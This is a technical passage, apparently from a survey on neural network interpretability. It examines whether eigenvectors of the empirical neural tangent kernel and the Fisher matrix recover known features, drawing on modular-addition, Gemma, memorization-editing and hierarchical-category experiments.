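Lin tested the eNTK on networks whose features are already known. The first was a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 29, keeping only the remainder after division by 29, so 20 + 15 gives 6. It has 512 hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs.

An earlier analysis had worked out how such a network solves the task. Each neuron in the hidden layer adds a wave in the first number, $a$, to a wave in the second number, $b$, and squares the sum. Squaring produces a product of two waves, which the following identity turns into waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$:

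$$2\cos A \cos B = \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

The output layer combines these so that the waves in $a+b$ reinforce one another at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. The known features are four families of waves, in $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Each family has 28 features, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies.

The eigenvalues of the trained network's eNTK had two blocks of 56, each ending in a sharp drop. The first block matched the families for $a$ and $b$, and the second matched those for $a+b$ and $a-b$. Lin measured the match by adding the squared cosine similarities between the eigenvectors in a block and the waves in a family. A perfect match would score 28, and 56 random directions would score about 2. The scores were about 27. Networks for other moduli (19, 23 and 31) also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

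This score shows that the first block contains functions of $a$ alone and functions of $b$ alone, and that the second contains functions of $a+b$ and functions of $a-b$. It compares whole spaces, so it does not show that any single eigenvector is a wave of one frequency. It also does not show that waves fit better than other functions. On 29 values, the 28 waves in $a$ can be combined to give every function of $a$ with an average of zero, so any other complete set of such functions would score the same.

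### Why one block appears before training

The first block was already present in the untrained network because, as Lin explains, every entry of a kernel that uses only the first layer's parameters contains the factor $x \cdot x'$, the dot product of the two inputs. The network receives each number in a pair as a list of 29 digits, with one 1 and 28 0s, so the dot product is 2 if both numbers match, 1 if one matches and 0 if neither does. The pair (3, 5) therefore has zero similarity to (4, 6), whatever the weights are.

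With random initial weights, the network treats all numbers much alike, so the remaining nonzero similarities are roughly equal. Replacing every $a$ with $a+1$ therefore barely changes the kernel, and waves are eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry. The first block follows from how the network receives its inputs, so an untrained network is an essential control here, as it is for SAEs.

The second block passes this control. The network fitted its training pairs long before it could add unseen pairs, a delay known as grokking. Around the 90th pass through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly from 0% to 100%, and the second block appeared in the eigenvalues at the same time. The eigenvectors changed more gradually, moving towards the waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$ both before and after the jump.

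In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) observed a similar change in a network for addition modulo 97. They averaged the eNTK over all pairs with the same sum, which gave a matrix with 97 rows. Its leading eigenvectors developed into waves that became sharper long after the network had fitted its training data. Because of the averaging, these eigenvectors could only be functions of the sum, so the researchers could not have found the other families in this experiment.

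They also propose a reason why the kernel keeps changing. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, prevents a network from fitting its labels exactly. For the kind of network they studied, with a constant kernel, the fraction of the label left unfitted along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\Lambda$ is

$$\frac{2\lambda_W}{\Lambda + 2\lambda_W}$$

where $\lambda_W$ is the strength of the decay, suitably scaled. With $\lambda_W = 1$, for example, 20% remains if the eigenvalue is 8 and 50% remains if it is 2. The remaining error continues to change the weights, and under some further assumptions it strengthens the kernel along the waves that the task requires. This could explain how a new block of eigenvectors can form after the training data already seem to have been learned.

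### A transformer that uses only a few frequencies

Lin's second test used a single-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers trained on modular addition typically use only a few "key frequencies", which differ between training runs. This test is stricter than the first because the eigenvectors have to match waves at those frequencies, not just any function of the sum.

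In the main run, the key frequencies were 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate eNTK for each layer, using only that layer's parameters. For the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each answer, the top five eigenvectors matched the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies with a score of 3.97 out of 4. The fifth eigenvector accounts for a constant. In earlier layers, the top eigenvectors matched waves in $a$ and $b$ instead, as expected from how the network solves the task.

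Lin repeated the experiment with four more random seeds and a fixed amount of training. The match for the unembedding matrix was closer in the networks that had learned the task better:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs | Key frequencies | Match with waves in $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 out of 4 |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 out of 8 |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 out of 6 |
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 out of 8 |

The unembedding result is less distinctive than it looks, because the eNTK for the unembedding matrix contains only the dot products between the final activations for different inputs. Its eigenvectors are the same as the scores PCA gives each input, except that PCA first subtracts the mean. PCA on the final activations should therefore find nearly the same waves.

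For earlier layers, the eNTK, unlike PCA, can give less weight to differences in the activations that have little effect on the network's output. Lin shows that each entry is the product of two factors. The first measures how similar two inputs' activations are when they enter the layer, and the second measures how similarly changes to the layer's output affect the network's final output. If the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the entry is 0.09.

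In earlier versions of the paper, Lin also tested the small superposition networks of Elhage and colleagues. One had 50 features but only 10 hidden dimensions. The eigenvalues of the flattened eNTK dropped sharply after the 50th, and the top eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one. This is encouraging, but the test was unusually favorable because the network has a separate output for each feature and the flattened kernel has separate rows for each output. Lin also had to rescale the kernel to make the less important features visible.

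### Computing eigenvectors without building the matrix

For a language model, the eNTK is far too large to store. Lin's third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model with 18 layers, on 1,024 passages of text. The model computes a score for each of 262,144 possible next tokens, so the flattened eNTK would have about 268 million rows. Lin reduced this to 655,360 rows by replacing the token scores with the 640 numbers of the residual stream, which gives equivalent eigenvectors up to a linear map. The smaller matrix still has about 430 billion entries.

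The Lanczos method, which Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950, finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix without storing it. It needs only a way to multiply the matrix by a vector $v$. For the eNTK, this takes two steps:

$$Kv = J(J^\top v)$$

The first step, $J^\top v$, combines the gradients for all the data points into one vector with an entry per parameter. The second step computes how much the outputs would change if the parameters moved along that vector. Standard software for training networks can do both without constructing $J$ or $K$.

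Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $K$ turns it toward the top eigenvectors, because each multiplication scales the part along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. With the eigenvalues 9, 5 and 1 from the four-token example, three equal parts would have sizes in the ratio 729 to 125 to 1 after three multiplications. The Lanczos method makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones and keeps all the vectors. It then finds the eigenvectors of a much smaller matrix that describes how $K$ acts on the space they span. Lin used two steps for each eigenvector required, so finding 25 eigenvectors took 50 steps.

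Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, developed another way to save computation when a network has many outputs. They proved that the error of their approximation shrinks as one over the square root of the network's width, so a network four times as wide has about half the error. The proof applies to networks at initialization, so it gives no guarantee for a trained language model.

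### Grammatical features in a language model

Lin took the 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage was 64 tokens long and stopped just before a word from one of eight parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and punctuation, with 128 passages for each. Lin kept a passage only if the model's predicted next word had the same part of speech as the real one. Lin also automatically labeled six other properties of the predicted word, such as whether it was plural or in the past tense, for a total of 14 features.

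For each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of an eNTK based only on the parameter matrix that writes the output of the layer's neurons to the residual stream. Each eigenvector had 640 numbers per passage, which Lin reduced to a single score. Lin then used half of the passages to choose the best eigenvector for each feature and tested it on the other half.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the feature scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. As a baseline, Lin applied the same procedure to the top 25 principal components of the residual stream at each layer. The eNTK did better on 13 of the 14 features, by about 0.03 on average across all 14. Some of the scores were:

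| Feature of the next word | eNTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |

The advantage was fairly consistent across three more random selections of passages, in which the eNTK did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 features. Some eigenvectors were also easy to interpret without labels. The 20 passages that scored highest on one eigenvector from layer 16 all stopped before the base form of a verb, after phrases such as "didn't want to" and "started to".

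The comparison does not show that gradients caused the improvement. The eNTK in this experiment depends on the activations of neurons inside each layer, while the baseline used the residual stream. Those neurons might separate grammatical categories better than the residual stream does, even without information about the model's outputs. Applying PCA to the same neurons would test this.

Lin did not compare the eNTK with an SAE, because 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one. The eNTK therefore has a practical advantage when data are scarce, but researchers could still make the comparison by training an SAE on more text and testing its latents on the same passages. Without that test, it is unclear whether the eNTK finds features that SAEs miss, or whether its eigenvectors are less specific than SAE latents.

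The selection of passages also made grammar unusually prominent. Parts of speech were equally common by design, the stories used simple language, and the model's prediction always agreed with the text on the part of speech. On ordinary text, the top 25 eigenvectors might represent something else, such as the topic or the language. Gemma-3-270M is also very small by current standards, and no later study has repeated the test on a larger language model.

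All of Lin's evidence is correlational. Changing the parameters along $J^\top u$ would not show whether the model uses the feature, because by definition a small change in that direction alters the outputs in proportion to $u$. A more informative experiment, similar to the one suggested earlier for parent latents, would be to remove the part of the activations that an eigenvector depends on and check whether only the related predictions get worse.

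## What do the top eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix pick out?

The Fisher information matrix ranks directions in a network's parameter space by how strongly they affect its predictions. Its eigenvectors are closely related to the parameter directions $J^\top u$, where $u$ is an eigenvector of the eNTK. Experiments suggest that the top Fisher eigenvectors pick out mechanisms that many inputs share, rather than concepts.

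### What a large eigenvalue means

Suppose a network gives a score to each possible output, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For one input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the scores with respect to the parameters. The Fisher matrix is the average over inputs

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x J_x^\top \big(\text{diag}(p_x) - p_x p_x^\top\big) J_x$$

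where $\text{diag}(p_x)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $F$ has one row and one column per parameter.

If the parameters change by a small vector $\delta$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is on average approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. A small step of length $\epsilon$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore produces a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\epsilon^2$. If two eigenvalues are 100 and 1, a step along the first eigenvector produces 100 times the divergence of an equally long step along the second. A step along the second would have to be ten times as long to produce the same divergence.

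The matrix in the middle of the formula gives more weight to inputs on which the network is uncertain. With two possible outputs, it multiplies the squared change in the difference between their scores by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one output. This factor is 0.25 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.01 when they are 99% and 1%, so the same change in scores counts about 1/25 as much in the second case.

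The Fisher matrix is also related to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a term that depends on the network's remaining errors, so researchers often call directions with large Fisher eigenvalues high-curvature directions.

### One decomposition over data and weights

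Without the softmax weighting, the Fisher matrix is $J^\top J$ divided by the number of inputs, where $J$ is the same matrix of gradients as in the eNTK, $JJ^\top$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of the eNTK with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$J^\top J\,(J^\top u) = J^\top (JJ^\top u) = \lambda\, J^\top u$$

so $J^\top u$ is an eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the same eigenvalue. Its length is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which makes $v = J^\top u/\sqrt{\lambda}$ the unit eigenvector. In the other direction, $u = Jv/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

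For example, take two inputs and three parameters, with gradients $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Both inputs depend on the first parameter, and each also depends on one of its own. The nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 1:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern over the two inputs | Direction over the three parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 0 | None | (1, −1, −1) |

The vectors in the table are not scaled to length one. The top direction lies mostly along the shared parameter and moves both outputs together. The next one separates the inputs using only their private parameters. The last one changes neither output.

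With softmax outputs, the correspondence holds only if each input's rows of $J$ are first multiplied by a square root of that input's middle matrix. The kernel that matches the Fisher matrix is therefore a weighted eNTK. Lin used an unweighted eNTK for Gemma, so its eigenvectors do not correspond exactly to the model's Fisher eigenvectors.

The weighting also changes the eigenvalues. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) proved that very wide networks with random weights have a few eigenvalues, one for each output, that are far larger than the others. Without softmax, these large eigenvalues approach a single value as the network gets wider, but softmax spreads them out. When Karakida and colleagues trained a wide network to classify artificial data, the largest softmax Fisher eigenvalue fell towards zero as the network's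 predictions became certain, while the largest eigenvalue of the unweighted matrix stayed constant. A small Fisher eigenvalue can therefore mean that the network has learned something thoroughly. This matters less for language models, which can rarely predict the next word with certainty.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

The best argument for treating Fisher eigenvalues as a scale comes from physics. Many scientific models have dozens of parameters, but only a few combinations of them noticeably affect the predictions. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews these "sloppy" models. The combinations that affect the predictions, called stiff, have large Fisher eigenvalues, and the sloppy ones have small eigenvalues.

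*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows how this hierarchy arises in a model of particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters give the rates at which a particle stays put or jumps up to three sites in either direction. An observer who sees the particles after one step can read each parameter directly from the number of particles at one site. At that point all seven Fisher eigenvalues are equal, so there is no hierarchy yet.

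After several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The top three eigenvectors now correspond, in order, to the rate at which particles appear, their average drift and their rate of diffusion, which are the three quantities in the standard diffusion equation. The remaining eigenvectors describe finer details of the distribution's shape, which become harder to measure.

Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 13-parameter model of a magnet. As they observed fewer of its spins, two eigenvalues hardly shrank, while the others fell at every step. The directions for those two eigenvalues corresponded to the temperature and the external magnetic field. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Machta, 2021) connects stiff and sloppy directions with the directions that renormalization treats as relevant and irrelevant.

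In both models, the hierarchy appeared only when the observations became coarser. The Fisher matrix ranks parameter directions relative to a choice of observable, so a network has no single Fisher ranking. For a language model, the usual choice is the full next-token distribution, averaged over a collection of text. A researcher studying deception would need a Fisher matrix for that behavior, and its top eigenvectors could be quite different.

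### Bayesian renormalization

Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, turn the Fisher ranking into a procedure for removing detail. They start from the fact that after $T$ observations, the uncertainty about a model's parameters along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about $1/\sqrt{T\lambda}$. Suppose two eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and two candidate models differ by 0.2 along one of the eigenvectors. With 100 observations, the uncertainties are 0.01 and 0.1, so an observer can distinguish the models whichever eigenvector they differ along. With four observations, the uncertainties are 0.05 and 0.5, so a difference along the second eigenvector is no longer visible. Discarding data thus blurs sloppy directions first, and the amount of data sets how much detail remains, as distance or energy does in physics.

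They tested the idea on an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, trained on images of handwritten digits. Its encoder had 15,680 weights. They removed the weights with the smallest Fisher values first, and could remove more than half with little loss of quality. The Fisher values had a gap at about 0.1. Up to that gap, the method worked better than removing weights at random or removing the smallest weights. Beyond it, removing the smallest weights worked better.

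This experiment supports using the Fisher matrix to find unimportant weights, but it did not use eigenvectors. Berman and colleagues ranked individual weights by the diagonal entries of the matrix, which can miss redundancy. If two weights have exactly the same effect on the output, their part of the Fisher matrix might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix are 1, so the two weights look equally important. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the second is zero because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the model's output. The experiment did not test whether the surviving weights had any interpretable meaning.

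### Class labels at the top of the spectrum

In image classifiers, researchers have a fairly precise account of the largest eigenvalues. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, computed the gradient for each image under every label it could have had, then averaged these gradients in several ways. For a classifier with ten classes, the spectrum typically has four parts:

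| Eigenvalues, from largest | Source |
|---|---|
| 1 | The average gradient over everything |
| 9 | Differences between the averages for each true class |
| 90 | Averages for each pair of true class and other possible label |
| The rest | Variation among images within these groups |

To confirm the sources, Papyan removed each set of averages from the calculation and checked that the matching group of eigenvalues disappeared.

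The top eigenvectors of a classifier's Fisher matrix therefore mostly reflect the list of labels, which the researchers already knew. Interpretability researchers usually want intermediate features, such as the ears and wheels a network might use to recognize cats and cars, and this account gives no reason to expect those among the top eigenvectors.

### The local interaction basis

To find intermediate features, researchers can apply the same mathematics to activations instead of weights. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, wanted directions that matter for the network's later computation, not just those with high variance. Their method works backwards from the last layer:

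1. Run PCA on a layer's activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others to have equal variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian, which records how much each feature of the next layer changes when the current layer's activations change.
3. Use the top eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, combined over the dataset, as the new directions, and drop those with almost no effect on the next layer.

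This matrix is related to the Fisher matrix, but it uses activations instead of parameters and the next layer instead of the output probabilities.

The method worked well on small networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At every layer, it isolated one direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. In the final layer, this direction alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group, the network's accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

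For modular addition, about 14 PCA directions in the middle layer seemed irrelevant to the output across five transformers, compared with only 3 directions from the new method. But the new directions were not consistently better at isolating single frequencies.

In GPT-2 Small, the top four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. PCA found very similar directions. The rest were not particularly interpretable under either method, and the new method made the connections between layers only slightly sparser. Position strongly affects what GPT-2 computes, so a method that ranks directions by influence should rank it near the top. But a researcher learns little from this about what the text means. Like PCA, the method has too few directions to separate features in superposition.

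### Shared and memorized weights

In a larger experiment, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used curvature to divide a network's weights by how many inputs rely on them. The network was OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, so the researchers could check which passages it had memorized.

The full Fisher matrix of such a model is too large to store. They used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and needs only two small matrices for it:

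$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \text{average of } gg^\top, \quad A = \text{average of } aa^\top$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. Each eigenvector of the approximation is the Kronecker product of an eigenvector of $G$ and one of $A$, and the curvature along it is the product of their eigenvalues. If $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $A$ has 5 and 1, the four curvatures are 15, 5, 3 and 1.

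Earlier research linked memorization to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can destroy the network's recall of a particular example. Averaging the curvature over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose a mechanism that all inputs share has a curvature of 1 on each of 100 inputs, and a memorized passage has a curvature of 10 on one input and 0 on the others. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the shared mechanism ranks higher.

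Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the low-curvature components from some of the weight matrices in three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. In the example with four products, this would leave just the first component, which supplies 15 of the 24 units. The model's exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

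| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% for companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Arithmetic may depend on narrowly used directions, or the model may have memorized many of the sums.

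These results are strong evidence that high average curvature marks widely shared parts of the weights, but weaker evidence that finding those parts requires the Fisher matrix. Choosing which components to remove by the singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no data, reduced recitation to 3.0% on the same passages. On a separate set of famous quotations, recitation was 16.1% with K-FAC and 17.5% with singular values. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on these quotations in a smaller language model, and in an image model trained with some false labels. After editing, the image model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images with K-FAC and 58.9% with singular values.

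The experiment also compared large bands of components rather than individual ones, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the approximation. These errors can be substantial. In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) tested a more detailed approximation on a network with about 8,000 parameters, small enough to compute the true Hessian. Even with 16 Kronecker products, the approximation accounted for only 42.3% of the matrix by their measure. They also found that compressing certain pairs of layers together in larger language models did more damage than the sum of compressing each layer alone. K-FAC ignores this interaction. A rough approximation may separate shared weights from memorized ones but still get individual eigenvectors wrong.

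### Adding a contrast in meaning

Sensitivity can be combined with information about meaning. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, compute a Fisher matrix over a layer's activations for two groups of inputs. One group changes an input's wording or appearance but preserves its meaning, and the other changes its meaning. They then look for directions $v$ with a high ratio

$$\frac{v^\top F_{\text{change}}\, v}{v^\top (F_{\text{preserve}} + \epsilon I)\, v}$$

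where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 10 in both groups, and another has 2 in the meaning-changing group and 0.5 in the other. An ordinary Fisher ranking puts the first direction on top. The ratio is about 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the contrast reverses their order.

In language and vision models, the resulting directions distinguished changes in meaning from other changes better than directions based on covariance. Interventions along them also affected meaning selectively. Tanvir and Zhong state that predictive sensitivity does not establish meaning without such semantic constraints and tests. Because researchers have to decide in advance which differences count as meaningful, the method is less suited to discovering unexpected features.

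### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) goes further and deliberately removes the Fisher ranking. Rosser wanted to find out what a language model had learned from 5,000 instruction-response examples. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which the weights would move to improve the model's response. Similar gradients suggest that examples teach similar skills.

According to Rosser, high-curvature directions dominate the raw gradients, "drowning out semantic structure". The method therefore projects each gradient onto the top 50 approximate Fisher eigenvectors of each trained module and divides each coordinate by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. For example, a gradient with coordinates 10 and 1 along eigenvectors with eigenvalues 100 and 1 becomes $(1, 1)$. Sparse dictionary learning, the idea behind SAEs, then breaks the rescaled gradients into 500 directions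 called atoms.

After the rescaling, all the kept directions have roughly equal curvature, so the eigenvectors no longer single out particular directions, just as in PCA when eigenvalues are equal. The directions must instead come from the sparsity penalty. The Fisher matrix still determines which subspace to keep, but it no longer ranks the directions within it.

The clearest atoms corresponded to types of task, such as short factual answers, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, rather than to topics such as science or history. Adding or subtracting an atom's direction in the weights could change the model's behavior. One atom raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and another stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in 50% of responses. Most atoms were much less clear. Coherence, the average cosine similarity between the raw gradients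 of an atom's top examples, was above 0.5 for only 5 of the 500 atoms and below 0.1 for 457.

These results show that useful directions can emerge without the Fisher ranking, but not that the ranking would have hidden them, because the main experiments did not include a version without the rescaling. Still, other researchers have similar reasons for caution about the top eigenvectors. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) used top Hessian eigenvectors to divide a model's progress during training into separate skills. In a model learning to add, they recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which was not visible in the ordinary loss curves. But they warn that the very top eigenvectors probably reflect weights oscillating during training, and they discarded directions along which the loss had not fallen overall.

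### Reading eigenvectors as concepts

These experiments support using the top Fisher eigenvectors to find a subspace that matters, but give less reason to attach a concept to each eigenvector. The animal-vehicle direction is the best example of a single interpretable direction, and it comes from a small network for which telling animals from vehicles is a large part of the task. In language models, the clearest results came from broad bands of weights, from an added contrast in meaning, or from a sparse dictionary.

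Another reason for caution is that the eigenvectors depend on how the network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change what the network computes. For example, if a network with one hidden neuron outputs $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, then at $x = 1$ with both weights equal to 1, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the top eigenvector gives the weights equal importance. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the output the same for every $x$, but the gradient becomes $(0.5, 2)$, so the top eigenvector points mostly along $w_2$. In larger networks, such rescaling can also change the eNTK's eigenvectors, because it changes how much each layer contributes to the kernel. A concept that the network uses should not depend on this scaling. The local interaction basis reduces a similar problem for activations by first giving them equal variance in every direction.

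To test whether individual eigenvectors can be interpreted on their own, researchers could randomly rotate the top 25 within the subspace they span, then score the original and rotated directions against the same known features. If the original eigenvectors matched single features much better than the rotated ones, the eigenvalue ranking would be picking out meaningful directions. If both sets matched equally well, only the subspace would be informative, and researchers would need another criterion, such as sparsity, to find features within it.

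## Does a larger eigenvalue mean a more general feature?

A larger eigenvalue means a more general feature when the data form a regular hierarchy and every item has equal weight. Otherwise, an eigenvalue measures only how strong a pattern is. A pattern can be strong because many different inputs share it, but also because a few inputs occur very often or produce large activations.

### Four species

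Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use an example with four species. All four have one property in common. The canary and the salmon can also move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each species has one property of its own, such as the rose's petals. Counting the properties that each pair shares gives a kernel matrix:

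| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Its eigenvectors, not scaled to length one, are:

| Eigenvalue | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None (all alike) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Animal or plant |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Canary or salmon |
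| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Oak or rose |

If we keep only the first two eigenvectors, each species has two scores. The two animals have the same scores, as do the two plants, so this coarse description distinguishes the kingdoms but not the species within them.

Saxe and colleagues give a rule for the eigenvalues of such trees. Take any item, add up its similarities to everything in its own category, including itself, and subtract its similarities to everything in a neighboring category at the same level. For animals and plants, this gives (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, and for the canary and the salmon it gives 3 − 2 = 1. If $a$ is the similarity of a species to itself, $b$ the similarity within a kingdom and $c$ the similarity across kingdoms, the two eigenvalues differ by

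$$(a + b - 2c) - (a - b) = 2(b - c)$$

The broad distinction therefore ranks higher whenever species resemble members of their own kingdom more than members of the other. If $b$ were −1 and $c$ were 0, the order would reverse, with an eigenvalue of 2 for the kingdom distinction and 4 for the species distinctions. Saxe and colleagues suggest that a similar reversal could explain why people often learn middle-level categories such as "bird" before "animal".

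### Broad distinctions come first in training

Saxe and colleagues also worked out the order in which a network learns these distinctions. Their network has two layers of weights and is linear, so it predicts a species' properties by multiplying the input by two matrices. The strength of each distinction in the data is its singular value $s$, which here is the square root of the eigenvalue: about 2.6 for the first, 1.7 for the kingdoms and 1 for the species. The strength $a$ that the network has learned so far grows according to

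$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed. Growth is slow while $a$ is small, because each layer learns in proportion to the weights in the other. Starting from a small value $\epsilon$, learning a distinction takes a time of about

$$\frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The network therefore learns to distinguish animals from plants in about 60% of the time it needs to tell individual species apart. With a single layer of weights, the factor $1/s$ disappears and the network learns all the distinctions at nearly the same time.

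The derivation assumes squared error, a small learning rate, small random initial weights and perpendicular inputs, so the inputs carry no information about which species are alike. For larger hierarchies, Saxe and colleagues generated each property by passing a random value down a regularly branching tree, with a small chance that the value flips at each branch. Under these assumptions, the eigenvalues get smaller at each level from the root to the leaves.

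Nonlinear networks can follow the same order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 passes through the data, the transformer had learned the classes of animals and plants. Narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200.

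Another of their experiments used two common labels and two rare ones, with no hierarchy among them. The model separated the common labels by step 13, began to recognize the rare ones around step 30, and stopped confusing them by about step 55. The larger singular values belonged to the more frequent labels, so learning order alone can't show that a feature is general.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that individual singular directions mostly had no clear meaning in simplified samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text. They got recognizable groups of words, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months, only when they combined the signs of a word's scores on the top five to seven directions. The top direction alone gave broad groups that were hard to interpret, and adding more directions made the groups narrower.

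Baratin and colleagues found a related order in a nonlinear image classifier. They mixed 10,000 handwritten digits with 1,000 difficult examples, which were either Japanese characters or digits with random labels. The network's tangent kernel aligned faster and more closely with the labels of the ordinary digits than with those of the difficult examples. They compare this to the behavior of deep linear networks. However, the ordinary digits were both easier and ten times as common, so this result does not isolate the effect of generality either.

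The order can also disappear with further training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. The simplest language had two colors and four shapes, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. Early in training, the similarity between two inputs roughly followed the number of attributes they shared. If it matched that number exactly, the color distinction would have an eigenvalue of 4 and each of the three shape distinctions would have an eigenvalue of 2, because each color covers four labels and each shape covers two.

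With enough capacity and training, the transformers moved towards a state in which all eight labels are equally far apart. The seven eigenvalues that separate the labels are then equal, so color no longer ranks above shape. A spectrum can therefore depend on when training stopped, though the experiment does not establish whether a large language model ever reaches this state.

### Strength without generality

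The four-species example breaks if the animals have more properties of their own. Suppose the canary and the salmon each have ten private properties instead of one. Each animal's similarity to itself rises from 3 to 12, and every other entry of the matrix stays the same. The eigenvectors are now:

| Eigenvalue | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
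| 4.6 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The contrast between the canary and the salmon now ranks second. The same cutoff after two eigenvectors separates the animals from each other but merges the plants, so the description is fine-grained for animals and coarse for plants. Animals and plants still have different scores on the top eigenvector, but neither eigenvector above the cutoff represents only that distinction. The order changes once the animals' self-similarity passes 6.

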